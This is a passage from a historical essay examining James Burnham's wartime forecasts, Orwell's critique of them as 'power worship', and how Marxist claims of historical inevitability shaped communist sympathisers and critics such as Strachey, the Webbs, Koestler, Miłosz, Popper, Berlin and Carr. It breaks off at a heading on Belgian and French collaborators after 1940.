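Burnham wrote that a theory is better tested by events it makes intelligible in advance than by those it explains afterwards. Orwell applied that test to Burnham's own predictions. According to The Orwell Foundation, *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* first appeared in the magazine Polemic in May 1946, when most of the forecasts could be checked against events. The table combines the predictions Orwell collected with some he left out. The forecasts of 1944 and 1945, and the one about when Germany would attack Russia, come from Orwell's quotations and summaries.

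| What Burnham predicted | When he wrote it | Who was winning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German military victory is "in any case likely", and the unification of Europe around Germany is irreversible | 1940 | Germany, which had just defeated France | Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Allies occupied and divided it |
| Germany, Japan and the United States will be the cores of three super-states | 1940 | Germany and Japan were both expanding | The United States and the Soviet Union became the two superpowers |
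| Russia will split, with the west falling to Europe and the east to Asia | 1940, and again in 1941 | In 1940 Germany, though the Soviet Union was also gaining territory; in late 1941 Germany, whose army was outside Moscow | The Soviet army took Berlin in 1945, and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991 |
| The presidential election of 1940 may be the last regular one in American history, or the next to last | Winter of 1940–41 | Roosevelt had just won his third term | Elections continued on schedule |
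| The United States will fully join the war in 1941 unless Britain and Germany make peace | Winter of 1940–41 | Germany | The United States entered the war in December 1941 |
| Germany will not attack Russia until it has defeated Britain | Early 1941 | Germany, with Britain the only great power against it | Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, with Britain undefeated |
| Russia will combine with Japan to prevent Japan's total defeat | Early 1944 | The Allies; Japan was retreating | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
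| Soviet power will spread over the whole of Eurasia | Winter of 1944–45 | The Soviet Union, which was advancing fast in eastern Europe | The Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe until 1989, but never western Europe, Turkey, Iran or India |

Of Burnham's forecasts, the one about when Germany would attack Russia was disproved soonest. In *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution*, a condensation of his book for the May–June issue of Partisan Review, Burnham (1941) began by remarking that nobody had foreseen the events of the past decade. He then argued that war between Germany and Russia would come later, because the managerial powers had to finish off capitalism first, but Germany invaded within weeks of the article's publication.

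Burnham later admitted this mistake, though Orwell does not mention the admission. In a note to a later printing, Burnham said that he had applied his theory too schematically and paid too little attention to military considerations. But he also claimed that the invasion confirmed his analysis, since it was part of the process by which Europe was absorbing western Russia. He counted both a long delay before the war and its early outbreak in his theory's favour, so the timing of the war did not test the theory.

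Orwell made the first forecast in the table sound firmer than it was by summarising it as the claim that Germany was bound to win. Burnham had written that the general outcome did not depend on a German victory, and that even if a coalition overthrew Hitler, one super-state would merely get a new name and some new leaders. This version is more cautious, but also harder to refute. Burnham's more definite predictions were often wrong. For example, he thought that any attempt to divide Europe into sovereign states again would collapse within twenty months.

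Burnham also correctly predicted that Britain would lose its empire and never again dominate Europe, and that the United States would try to take over Britain's position in the world. Orwell's list omits these predictions, though they are as much a part of Burnham's record as the failures.

### Orwell's diagnosis

Orwell focused more on when Burnham made his mistaken predictions than on the mistakes themselves. Burnham predicted that Germany would absorb Russia when Germany was winning, and three years later, when Russia was winning, he predicted that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell wrote that each time Burnham was "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening", and he called this habit a major mental disease with roots in cowardice and the worship of power.

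Orwell used "power worship" to mean admiring whoever is winning and assuming that they will keep winning. He thought the admiration produces the assumption. People who are impressed by strength see the current winner as invincible, so if the Germans have captured Tobruk, they think the Germans will surely capture Cairo. They also expect change to be faster and more complete than it is, and Orwell pointed out how often Burnham described states and classes as toppling, crumbling or dissolving.

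Orwell's main evidence was "Lenin's Heir", which Burnham published in Partisan Review in the winter of 1944–45. Its stated thesis was that Stalin had continued Lenin's revolution and not betrayed it, which Orwell found reasonable. But Orwell counted only five mentions of Lenin in twelve pages. Burnham spent much of the essay on Stalin's greatness. His examples included the huge banquets held in Moscow while Leningrad starved, and false charges against tens of thousands of people. Burnham also compared Soviet power to the One of Neoplatonist philosophy, which overflows into lower and lower levels of being. In his account, Soviet power absorbed the Baltic states, dominated the Balkans, influenced France and Italy, and thinned out into appeasement and infiltration in Britain and America. Orwell considered this an act of homage.

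Orwell allowed that there might be a tinge of irony in what Burnham wrote, and one sentence he quotes suggests more than a tinge. In it, Burnham says that when a ruler frames people on such a scale, the masses conclude either that the charges are partly true or that they must submit to so immense a power, which intellectuals then call a "historical necessity". Burnham precisely describes how people move from thinking a power is strong to thinking they must obey it, and his detachment suggests that he may not have made that move himself.

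Orwell extended his diagnosis to British intellectuals. If a pollster had asked in 1940 whether Germany would win the war, he wrote, the people who answered yes would have included a far higher percentage of the intelligent than those who answered no. He was guessing, since nobody took such a poll. He also had little doubt that hostile references to Nazism in the left-wing press dropped between 1939 and 1942, while Germany seemed to be winning, but he did not count them. Even a confirmed drop would be weak evidence, because communist papers softened towards Germany in 1939 when Moscow signed a pact with it. It would be more useful to compare the months before and after June 1941, because Germany was still winning after that date but Moscow was at war with it.

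The one real poll in the essay doesn't support Orwell. In a survey of American troops in Germany in the autumn of 1945, 51 per cent thought that Hitler had done much good before 1939. Orwell took this as a sign of American sympathy for Germany over Britain. But by the time of the survey Hitler was dead and Germany was in ruins, so the soldiers were not admiring a winner.

Orwell's argument is weakest where it infers admiration from Burnham's forecasts. A person can expect the Nazis to win and dread it. Orwell himself attributed intellectuals' defeatism partly to their ability to imagine the dreary years of war ahead more vividly than other people. Expecting a trend to continue is also usually sensible. It fails mainly at turning points, and there were unusually many between 1940 and 1945. The dates of Burnham's forecasts therefore show that he extrapolated, but Orwell had to rely on Burnham's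 tone to show that he worshipped power.

Some of Burnham's forecasts don't fit the pattern. In 1940 he predicted that the Soviet Union would break up, although it was gaining territory and had a pact with Germany. In early 1944 he predicted that Russia would rescue Japan, which was losing. Orwell attributed the second forecast to a new Russo-Japanese treaty. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because someone with an instinct to bow to the conqueror would have backed the Americans.

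### Who expects posts in the new order

Orwell's other explanation concerns Burnham's readers. He thought that the English admirers of Soviet Russia were largely scientists, teachers, journalists, broadcasters and officials, middling people who felt cramped by a partly aristocratic society and wanted more power and prestige. They saw, or thought they saw, a system in Russia that removed the upper class, kept the workers down and put people like themselves in charge. Burnham's theory predicted that this class would win, so Orwell called it the rationalisation of a wish.

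In the notation introduced earlier, a rise in *p*, the movement's chance of winning, matters more to people with a larger *R*, the reward for the winner's friends. Suppose *H*, *V* and *L* add up to 2 units for everybody, and *R* is 8 for an official who expects to run an industry and zero for a shopkeeper. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of siding with the movement rises by 3 units for the official and by 0.6 units, a fifth as much, for the shopkeeper.

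Orwell also thought that hoping for a post affects people's forecasts. Those who would do well under a new order have a motive to believe it is coming, so a large *R* can raise their estimate of *p*. This wishful thinking differs from power worship, in which a high *p* leads people to admire the movement and so raises *C*, the value they place on its aims. The two can occur together, but an admirer of strength should lose interest when the movement starts losing, while a hopeful official might go on believing it will win for years. Orwell used both explanations without separating them, and experiments on expected outcomes are a better way to find out whether either effect is real.

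Burnham had made a similar observation about the managers themselves. He found them the only social group that seemed confident, while bankers, workers and farmers were all gloomy, and he wrote that once managers begin to think about the coming changes they "get ready to welcome" them. He also wrote that the exiles from Nazi Germany included artists, politicians, shopkeepers and quite a few capitalists, but almost never a manager. He thought the managers stayed because they realised the new society was theirs. He gave no figures, and there are simpler explanations. Most exiles left because the regime persecuted them as Jews or political opponents, and a production manager who was neither had a good job and little reason to leave. Staying in a job is also a form of accommodation, and does not show that the managers had joined a movement.

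The theory also may not have offered much to the intellectuals Orwell had in mind. Burnham's strict definition of a manager excludes teachers, journalists and philosophy professors like himself. But in his last chapter he counted experts and propaganda specialists among the managers, so a writer could have hoped to be included.

People who expected a post in the new system could be badly wrong. Burnham described how German capitalists gained a breathing space by supporting the Nazis, and how some of the more capable ones became managers under them. He also cited Fritz Thyssen, who was the Nazis' leading supporter among the big industrialists before 1933 but ended up in exile and renounced them.

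### Whether Burnham worshipped power

Burnham expected to be accused of approving of what he predicted. He opened the book with a letter in which Machiavelli protests that describing monsters is not the same as recommending them. In the first chapter he said he was making no moral judgement, and in the last he said his conclusions conflicted with his interests and hopes. Orwell discounted these disclaimers. He thought Burnham described cruelty with relish, and concluded that Burnham sympathized with Germany for as long as it seemed to be winning.

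The book gives some basis for this. Burnham treats Germany's expansion, its success in war and the fanatical loyalty of its people as signs of a young society, and says that rising orders are more likely than old ones to use lies and terror on a large scale. If the new orders win, he adds, they "take care in due time of manners and morals". Orwell objected that this makes anything right as soon as the ruling class wants it. But Burnham may only have been describing how victors generally get to write the moral code. The book also never advises Americans to let Germany have its way, and Burnham expected the United States to fight for as much of the world as it could get.

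Orwell wrote that Burnham's mistakes do not disprove his theory, though they cast light on his reasons for holding it, and that Burnham had probably been more right than wrong about the present and the recent past. He accepted that power was passing to an oligarchy of technicians and bureaucrats, and he later set *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in a world of three super-states. In May 1946, while a Labour government was nationalising British industry, he also described capitalism as "now obviously doomed". Like Burnham, he was predicting that the current trend would continue, and he was wrong. But Orwell hated the drift towards oligarchy, so his example shows that people can expect a trend to continue without supporting it.

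Orwell's other predictions had mixed results. He thought that Soviet policy could lead only to a war with atomic bombs, which has not happened. He also thought that the regime would either become democratic or perish, and it perished 45 years later. He reasoned that slavery was no longer a stable basis for society and that Nazi crimes had to end in disaster. But Stalin's regime survived the famine and the purges and won the war, so cruelty does not reliably ruin the regimes that practise it. Orwell had a stronger argument about public opinion. Hitler attacked Russia while Britain was undefeated and America was preparing to fight, and Orwell thought that a leader who had to listen to ordinary people would have been less likely to take on all his enemies at once. By 1942 Burnham had come to a similar view, and admitted that free speech might have saved the Germans from some strategic errors.

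Burnham's life is the best evidence against Orwell's diagnosis. The Trotskyists he helped to lead had, by Le Blanc's count, only about 1,500 members in early 1938, whereas the Communist Party, which he had passed over, had the Soviet Union behind it. Le Blanc thinks the triumphs of Stalin and Hitler fed Burnham's doubts about Marxism, so success and failure did influence his beliefs, but they did not lead him to join the victors. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), little more than two years after "Lenin's Heir", he argued that the Soviet Union was already waging a third world war and that the United States had to take the offensive against it. He still thought Soviet power was formidable, and he now gave that as the reason to resist it, so a forecast of victory had led him to do what Schweller calls balancing.

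Orwell might have answered that Burnham had again moved to the stronger side, since in 1947 only the United States had the atomic bomb. That could explain Burnham's position in 1947, but not over the next thirty years. He remained one of America's leading anti-communists after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. He still sided with Western civilisation in 1964, when he argued in *Suicide of the West* that it had been shrinking for half a century and might well not survive.

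## Communism and the argument from historical necessity

Burnham had to make his own case that the managers would win, but the Marxists he had left inherited a forecast of victory as part of the doctrine of Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, Marx and Engels wrote that the fall of the bourgeoisie, the owners of capital, and the victory of the proletariat, the wage workers, were "equally inevitable". Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024) lists the sentence as one of two that Marx's critics usually pick out. Anyone who became a communist in the 1930s therefore accepted a prediction along with a programme, so it is hard to tell which attracted them.

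### How victory became part of the doctrine

Marx based his forecast on a theory that a society's tools, skills and labour become more productive until its forms of ownership hold them back, and a revolution then replaces those forms. Under capitalism, he thought, competition forces owners to invest in machinery and absorb their rivals, while slumps get worse and workers cannot afford what the factories could make. The same process gathers workers into large plants, where they learn to organise. Eventually the majority, who own no property, take over what a handful of owners hold.

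Lenin added the party to the argument from historical necessity. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) he argued that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism, so people who had mastered the theory had to lead them. A communist could now reason that the proletariat was bound to win, that the party knew the proletariat's real interests, and that anyone who opposed the party was therefore resisting the inevitable. The claim about the party is the weakest part, because even if the workers were certain to win, it would not follow that this party represented them. In 1904 Trotsky, then Lenin's opponent, warned that the party would take the place of the class and that a dictator would eventually take the place of the party.

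G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who grew up in a communist family, traced this confidence to Hegel in *Hegel in Marx*, one of the Gifford Lectures of 1996. Hegel had thought that a problem, once fully developed, yields its own solution, and Marx applied the idea to society. He wrote in 1859 that mankind takes up only problems it can solve, because a problem arises only when the material conditions for solving it exist or are forming. On this view, revolutionaries deliver a solution they did not design, as a midwife delivers a child. Cohen thought the idea patently false and blamed it for socialists' failure to work out what they would do with power. The idea also leads believers to see a deep slump with no remedy in sight as a sign that the remedy is near.

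Not all Marxists were always so confident. The *Manifesto* acknowledges that class struggles have sometimes ruined both sides. According to *Karl Marx's changing picture of the end of capitalism*, a 2017 British Academy lecture, the expectation that socialism would come from the collapse of capitalism rather than from the work of progressive parties arose especially after Marx's death. Lenin warned revolutionaries against waiting for an automatic collapse.

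Yet Lenin also wrote that communists must know that "the future at any rate is theirs", and that persecution only strengthens their movement. Rajani Palme Dutt, the British party's leading theorist, put this passage at the front of *Fascism and Social Revolution* (1934), a year after Hitler had destroyed the largest communist party in western Europe. A reader who accepted Lenin's claims had no reason to treat that defeat as evidence against his forecast.

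### Why anyone should help what is certain to happen

In the 1890s the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler argued that if socialism were certain, a socialist party would be as pointless as a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Socialists who thought they needed a party therefore couldn't really believe that socialism was certain. Georgi Plekhanov, who had done more than anyone to bring Marxism to Russia, gave the best-known Marxist answer in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), where he called Stammler's example "supremely absurd".

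His first point was that human action is among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. In his example, an event *A* will happen at time *T* if a sum of circumstances *S* exists by then, and *S* includes the work of one supporter, *a*. If this supporter hears the forecast, exclaims "Good!" and sleeps until *T*, the circumstances come only to *S* − *a*, because his own work was part of the sum. Somebody else may supply an equal force. If nobody does, *A* will come later than forecast, or less fully, or perhaps not at all.

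Plekhanov also gave good examples of people who believed in necessity without becoming passive. The Puritans thought that God had settled everything in advance, yet Plekhanov judged them the most energetic party in seventeenth-century England. He went further and claimed that awareness of an event's inevitability "can only increase" the energy of someone who sympathises with it and counts himself among its causes. His examples don't establish that, because he chose people famous for their energy, and historians would not have written about fatalists who did nothing.

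Plekhanov's reply answers the eclipse objection, but it also changes the claim. The revolution now happens only if enough people do the right things, rather than regardless of what they do. Let *q*₁ be the chance of a revolution if a certain person works for it, and *q*₀ the chance if he does not. If the two are equal, his work does not affect whether the revolution happens, and he needs some other reason to do it, as Stammler said. If *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀, the revolution was not certain without him.

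A Marxist can keep the claim of certainty by applying it to the group rather than to any individual. Suppose that a revolution needs 100,000 active supporters and that 150,000 people are sure to volunteer. The revolution is then certain, and human effort brings it about, yet any one volunteer could stay home without preventing it. Plekhanov ended with a calculation of this kind, in which the forecaster has already allowed for those who stay home, their replacements and the stimulating effect of the forecast itself. *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen*, an article on the website of the Circolo Rosselli Milano, gives Cohen's version, in which the revolution is inevitable because of what rational people will do.

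This is coherent, but the forecaster now has to explain why 150,000 rational people will volunteer when each could leave the work to the rest. The certainty of victory can't explain this, since it makes each person's help less necessary. They must want a reward, enjoy the comradeship, or think it their duty.

Marx gave a better reason in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society can shorten and lessen the birth pangs of the new order. Even if the outcome is fixed, its date and the suffering along the way may not be, and ending mass unemployment ten years sooner would justify a great deal of work. But as with Lindbergh's wave, the same reasoning gives opponents a reason to resist, if only to delay the outcome.

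Plekhanov wrote that forecasting the revolution may well weaken its opponents' resistance, though some will fight with the vigour of despair, and he counted this weakening among the circumstances that favour the revolution. If so, the forecast helps to make itself true, and a party has a motive to spread it whatever the evidence. The philosopher William Shaw found Plekhanov's treatment of free will and determinism unsatisfactory and considered the whole issue largely irrelevant to Marxism, but it is relevant to recruitment. Plekhanov's argument explains how a forecast might encourage supporters and discourage enemies. It leaves open whether a forecast could convert somebody who was neither, because the person he described already sympathised with the revolution before hearing that it was inevitable.

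### Strachey's argument by elimination

John Strachey tried to convert such people. He was a Labour member of parliament from 1929 to 1931, briefly followed Oswald Mosley out of the party, and left him as Mosley turned towards fascism. His book *The Coming Struggle for Power* appeared in November 1932, when nearly three million people in Britain were out of work. The Spectator's *Full Marx* (1932) called it far the best restatement of the communist gospel with any application to the England of the day. Time's *Bourgeois Bolshevik* later credited it with making him the most important populariser of Marxism outside Russia. Strachey was a fellow traveller, a public supporter of communism who was not a party member.

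He argued for communism by ruling out the alternatives. Capitalism could not return to free competition, because large firms and the states behind them had outgrown it. If capitalism continued as it was, the rivalry between those states would lead to war. Labour's gradual reforms needed a growing surplus that the system no longer produced, and fascism would only prop up the owners by force and bring war sooner.

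A reviewer of the time, in *The Changing Trend of Capitalism*, noticed that Strachey claimed both that communism was the goal to aim at and that people were "being irresistibly drawn" towards it. These claims need different evidence. Soviet claims to have abolished unemployment might support the first, but the second depended on every alternative failing, so if even one could work, communism might still be desirable but was no longer inevitable.

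One of them did work, at least for some decades. Governments in Sweden, the United States and eventually Britain found ways to manage slumps while keeping private ownership, and Strachey came to support such a programme in 1940. In a 1941 article, he asked why no working-class party in a highly developed Western industrial country had ever achieved power. After the war he served as a minister in the Labour government that built much of the British welfare state.

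Strachey's break with the communists suggests that their opposition to Hitler had been a large part of their appeal to him. He stayed with them after the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939, although communist parties soon began to oppose the war against Germany, and left the following spring, when Germany invaded Norway. Soviet power had not shrunk in the meantime, and the communist theory of history was the same as before, but the party no longer opposed Hitler. Strachey then contributed, with Gollancz and others, to *The Betrayal of the Left* (1941), which set out to refute the communist policy of the previous fifteen months.

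### The Webbs and the missing question mark

Sidney and Beatrice Webb were much less likely converts. They were the leading figures of the Fabian Society, which wanted to reach socialism by slow, lawful reform. In 1923 Sidney had given the Labour Party a rival doctrine of inevitability, the "inevitability of gradualness". In November 1935, when both were in their late seventies, they published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, an admiring two-volume work of some 1,200 pages. *Fabianisme et communisme*, a French study, describes the book as resembling a discovery, a conversion or a renunciation. It notes that Beatrice's views had already shifted by September 1931, before she had seen the Soviet Union.

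The Labour government, in which Sidney was colonial secretary, had collapsed in the financial crisis that August, which may help explain the change. Reed Gallery's *Case 7*, the catalogue of a New Zealand book exhibition, attributes it to the deepening crisis of capitalism and disappointment with Labour in office. The Webbs seem to have lost faith in the future they had expected before they came to believe in a Soviet one. In 1932 they toured the Soviet Union for two months, trusting their guides and the official statistics.

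The second edition, which the Left Book Club issued in 1937, dropped the question mark from the title. Critics have often cited this as a sign of credulity, and the timing was unfortunate, since Stalin had begun the Moscow show trials the year before. But the question mark had qualified only the words "a new civilisation", not the Webbs' forecast. In the epilogue, which a London magazine reprinted as *Is Soviet Communism a New Civilisation?* (Webb and Webb, 1936), they asked whether the system would spread to other countries and answered, "Yes, it will."

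The Webbs gave very little support for this. Their passage on whether communism will spread is one short paragraph, in which they say they cannot tell how, when, where or with what changes it will spread, or whether by violence or imitation. The epilogue has a better argument that the Soviet system would last. Foreign experts had predicted that the five-year plan would fail and that the new dams and factories would stand silent like the pyramids. By 1935 not even bitter enemies denied that Soviet industry was growing. Foreign ministers were arriving in Moscow to sign pacts, and the Red Army had a million men and the largest bombing force in the world. It was reasonable to think from this that the Soviet Union would survive, but a system can last for decades in one country without being adopted in any other. The Webbs even remarked that the empty steppe and the long winters inclined the country's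 people towards collectivism, which is, if anything, a reason to expect it to stay there.

Most of the epilogue, though, is about why the system was good, and the Webbs did not argue that it was good because it was going to win. They praised it for abolishing profit-making, involuntary unemployment and racial prejudice, and contrasted this with capitalist countries that destroyed harvests while millions went hungry. Much of what they said was false. They wrote, about two years after the famine of 1932–33, that the last three harvests seemed to show that the difficulties of collective farming were over. The Spectator's *The Empirical Society* (1935) praised them for presenting the Soviet Union as a rational and intelligible society. *Soviet Capitalism*, a socialist review in World Socialism, refused to join what it called a chorus of flattering praise, and pointed out that not even Stalin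 had yet claimed to have established communism.

Beatrice Webb's later writing also counts against the idea that she supported the Soviet Union because it seemed certain to win. The Spectator's *Mrs. Webb on Russia* (1941) reviewed her new introduction on the Russia of 1941 on 31 October, when German armies were close to Moscow. The reviewer found her picture rosy but thought it was the wrong time to say so. She was as warm about the Soviet Union when it looked close to defeat as she had been six years earlier.

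### What former communists said about their motives

In 1949 the Labour politician Richard Crossman collected essays by six former communists and sympathisers in *The God That Failed*. Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born journalist who joined the German party at the end of 1931, gave the clearest account of the argument from history. He recalled that capitalism was declining while the Soviet planned economy seemed to be rising steeply, and that this striking contrast led people to the obvious conclusion: "They are the future—we, the past."

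Even Koestler had other motives. Inflation had ruined his family. He was enraged that farmers were burning crops and drowning pigs to keep up prices while people went hungry. He saw the communists as the only force likely to stop the Nazis, who had made enormous gains in the election of 1930. He also described his relief at finding a theory that seemed to explain everything. That theory included the forecast of communist victory, but he gives no sign that the forecast alone would have persuaded him to join.

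The other contributors gave historical necessity less weight. The Italian novelist Ignazio Silone started from the injustices he had seen among the peasants of the Abruzzi. Richard Wright, the black American novelist, was moved by the thought of uniting scattered but kindred peoples, and said that the economics of communism had not attracted him. The French writer André Gide came to communism largely through the Gospels. Stephen Spender, an English poet, had lived in Germany among the unemployed and watched the Nazis rise, and he joined the British party for a few weeks during the Spanish Civil War. Louis Fischer, an American journalist in Moscow, had serious doubts by then but kept quiet because the Soviet Union was helping the Spanish Republic.

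These recollections come from people who had broken with communism, and they may have preferred to remember generous motives for an old mistake. But historical inevitability would also have been a good excuse, and only Koestler made much use of it. Strachey and the Webbs, writing at the time, gave far more space to unemployment and the failure of capitalism than to the certainty of victory, which fits the memoirs. Orwell suspected that Russia's English admirers hoped for better positions under a similar system. That may be true of some, but it hardly fits Silone, who spent years in hiding and exile.

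British membership figures help compare the two main motives for joining the Communist Party, despair over the slump and opposition to fascism. The party grew from fewer than 3,000 members in 1930 to nearly 18,000 in 1939, mostly after 1935, when unemployment was falling and fascism was advancing in Spain and central Europe. If despair had been the main cause, the party should have grown fastest in 1931 and 1932. It did grow then, but from a tiny base, and the growth stalled.

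A person who joined the communists to stop Hitler was balancing, in Schweller's terms, because he was helping to resist the power that threatened him most. Soviet strength still mattered to him, since a weak ally would have been no use against Germany. But he valued that strength because Germany might win, which is nearly the opposite of joining a movement because he thinks its victory is certain.

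### Necessity as an excuse

The forecast had more influence on what people were prepared to do after joining. Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940) is about this. Its hero, Rubashov, is an old revolutionary whose own party has arrested him on invented charges. In his cell he remembers the people he has sacrificed. One is Richard, a young communist in Germany just after the Nazis took power, who has been writing leaflets that admit the party's defeat, which the official leaflets deny. Rubashov tells him that the party can't be mistaken because it embodies the revolutionary idea in history, and expels him, which leaves him at the mercy of the police. Later Rubashov lets his secretary and lover, Arlova, go to her death because he thinks his own life is worth more to the party.

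Rubashov reasons in his diary that only the future will reveal who was right, so a revolutionary has to act on credit and hope that history will absolve him. The crimes are certain and come first, while the benefits that are supposed to make up for them lie in a future that nobody alive can inspect. If the forecast is certain and the benefits are vast, almost any crime looks justified. Suppose that a policy kills a million people and has a chance *p* of saving ten million. Someone who only adds up lives will approve of it whenever *p* is above 0.1, so an official who is sure of the theory will go ahead where one who thinks *p* is below 0.1 would stop.

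Even a correct forecast of socialism's victory would not show that abandoning Richard helped to bring it about. Rubashov also had to believe that this particular betrayal was necessary, and the party supplied such beliefs without evidence. If victory really was inevitable, the betrayal was harder to excuse, because the party would have won without it.

Koestler also used necessity to explain why old Bolsheviks had confessed to absurd crimes at the Moscow trials. Rubashov confesses as a last service to the party, though he gives in after days of interrogation under a glaring lamp. Some of the real defendants may have reasoned as he did, but the secret police also deprived prisoners of sleep, beat them and threatened their families. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that investigators had used torture to obtain such confessions. Koestler had never been a Soviet prisoner, and his explanation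 appealed to intellectuals partly because it portrayed the defendants as intellectuals like them.

### Polish writers under Soviet power

There was a similar dispute about Poland, where the Communist Party grew quickly after 1944 under Red Army occupation. Czesław Miłosz, a poet who had served the new government as a diplomat until he broke with it in 1951, described in *The Captive Mind* (1953) how writers he knew had come to accept its doctrine. He thought a convincing argument had put far more pressure on them than the state had. Writers who had seen Warsaw destroyed felt that their old beliefs were empty and their work useless. The doctrine gave them an audience and a purpose, and it presented the new order as being as unavoidable as a natural process. The Soviet Union's defeat of Germany and its rule over half of Europe seemed to confirm this.

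Miłosz compared the doctrine to a pill in a novel by Stanisław Ignacy Witkiewicz that makes people serene and indifferent to the fall of their country. He also described "Ketman", a word he took from an account of Persia, which meant publicly professing a creed while privately rejecting it. Writers who practised Ketman were not converts like those who had swallowed the pill, since they would hardly have needed to pretend if the argument had convinced them.

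Gustaw Herling, a Polish writer who had survived a Soviet labour camp and described it in *A World Apart* (1951), objected that Miłosz had made ordinary motives seem philosophical. He thought fear and ambition explained far more than any belief about history. Writers' working conditions gave his view considerable support. The state controlled publishing, paid loyal writers well and could keep others out of print. In January 1949 the writers' union adopted socialist realism, the official Soviet style, which gave writers who wanted to earn a living a strong reason to believe the doctrine.

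Events after Stalin's death in 1953 help to decide between these explanations. Soviet power did not weaken much, as the invasion of Hungary showed in 1956, but the penalties for dissent in Poland fell. In 1955 Adam Ważyk, formerly one of the strictest enforcers of the official style, published a poem attacking the lies and misery of the new Poland. Jerzy Andrzejewski, the novelist whom Miłosz portrayed as "Alpha", left the party two years later. If belief in an unstoppable Soviet future had kept these writers loyal, they should have stayed loyal a little longer, so Herling's explanation fits the timing better. It isn't a complete explanation, because by then the writers had also learned more about Stalin's crimes and seen how badly the system worked, either of which could have changed a sincere conviction.

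Miłosz may still have been right about how the writers felt. A frightened person who decides that resistance is futile as well as dangerous no longer has to think of himself as a coward. In that case, the writers conformed out of fear, and their belief in historical necessity made conforming easier to live with.

### Popper on the morality of the future

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper attacked the moral side of the argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Some people believe that might is right, so that whoever rules sets the standard of good and bad. Popper thought that historicists, who claim to know where history is going, applied the same principle to the future by judging present actions by the standards of whoever will rule then.

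Engels had come close to saying this. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878) he held that no morality is finally true, but that proletarian morality has the best claim to last because it "represents the future". If every class has its own morality and no standard stands above them, one of the few ways left to compare them is by how long each will last. Marx's refusal to preach ideals, which Cohen traced to Hegel, also left no moral standard for judging socialism. Someone who has given up asking whether socialism is just can still ask whether it is coming, and may start to treat the answer as settling whether it is just.

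Popper answered that a forecast doesn't settle what a person should do. Someone who knew for certain that a brutal regime would rule the world in fifty years would still have to decide whether to help it, put up with it or resist it for as long as he could. Adopting the morality of the future is itself a moral choice, and it needs a reason. This objection applies to Rubashov, who left all judgement to history, but much less to the Webbs or Strachey, who had ordinary reasons, some of them good, for wanting what they predicted. Popper believed that Marx too was really moved by a moral reason, his hatred of exploitation, which his prophecy concealed.

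Popper also argued, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific means. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he argued, and nobody can scientifically predict a future discovery, because predicting it in detail would mean making it now. The argument is sound against detailed prophecies covering centuries, but it doesn't rule out short or conditional forecasts, such as that an army without fuel will lose. Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a stronger objection to Marx in practice. A law of nature holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx had observed a few decades of English factory life and treated the trend he saw there as a law.

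Cohen's later position shows that people could support socialism without believing it was inevitable. In the preface to his Gifford Lectures, he called trust in history a disastrous mistake that did much to cause Marxism's failure. He added that ending oppression by the market was just as worth fighting for after people stopped believing that history would ensure it.

### Berlin and Carr on inevitability

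Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford historian of ideas who had seen the revolution in Petrograd as a child, gave the lecture that became *Historical Inevitability* at the London School of Economics in 1953 and published it in 1954. He argued that if vast impersonal forces determine everything people do, blaming Hitler or Stalin for a massacre makes no more sense than blaming an earthquake. People who took determinism seriously would have to give up most of their everyday moral language, he said, and almost nobody does, though he did not claim this proved determinism false. He suspected that people often appealed to inevitability to avoid facing responsibility for their own choices.

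The alibi is real, but Berlin's explanation of it is open to question. Many philosophers think that people are responsible for what they do as long as they act on their own reasons, even if those reasons have causes. Determinism also differs from the claim that an outcome is inevitable. If everything has a cause, human decisions are among the causes, as Plekhanov said of revolutions, and different decisions would have led to different results. Popper's criticism fits Rubashov's case better than Berlin's does, because Rubashov says that he chose to betray Arlova and that history would prove him right. He never says that he could not have helped it.

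E. H. Carr, a former diplomat who was writing a long history of Soviet Russia, replied to both men in *What Is History?* (1961). He defined determinism as the belief that everything has causes and could have happened differently only if its causes had been different. He argued that everybody assumes this in daily life. If a normally friendly acquaintance suddenly becomes abusive, people look for a cause rather than treating the outburst as proof of free will. Historians do the same, and they can hold people morally responsible while explaining what led them to act. In Carr's view, nothing in history is inevitable except in the formal sense that a different result would have required different causes, and he said he would happily do without the word "inevitable".

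He also observed that nobody complains when historians treat the Norman Conquest as settled, but people do complain when the Russian Revolution is treated that way, because they or their friends suffered from it and still wish it had gone otherwise. This may explain why they ask what might have been, but the question still matters. One can't judge Lenin's decision to seize power in 1917 without some view of what would have happened if he had waited.

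Carr's defence works for historians, who explain events after they have happened, but it doesn't support a party's claim to know the result beforehand. In his formal sense, a communist defeat would be as inevitable as a communist victory, so inevitability gives nobody a reason to join either side.

Carr was less careful about how to judge the past. He held that historians have to assess it by the future they believe society is moving towards, and he compared the suffering caused by collective farming in Russia with the suffering caused by Britain's industrial revolution. By that standard, a verdict in 1961 on the famine of 1932–33 depended partly on what would become of the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist thirty years later. Those who condemned the famine in 1933 did not need to know the country's future, because they knew that the government was taking grain from starving people.

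## Collaborators in France and Belgium after the defeat of 1940

Communists had to take the victory of socialism largely on trust, because the revolution Marx predicted had not come in any advanced industrial country. By the summer of 1940, people who thought the future belonged to Germany could cite its conquests as evidence. Belgium had surrendered after eighteen days of fighting, and France had signed an armistice after six weeks. Many people in both countries concluded that their armies had lost because their whole political system was finished.

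Charles de Gaulle, a French general who had flown to London, explained the defeat differently in his broadcast of 18 June. He said that German tanks, aircraft and tactics had beaten France, and that a greater mechanical force could beat Germany later. He pointed to the British Empire and American industry. If he was right, the defeat was not evidence that parliaments were out of date. His explanation also better fitted the course of the war up to then. Poland, under an authoritarian government, had fallen in about five weeks, while Britain, with its parliament, was still fighting.

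### De Man's manifesto

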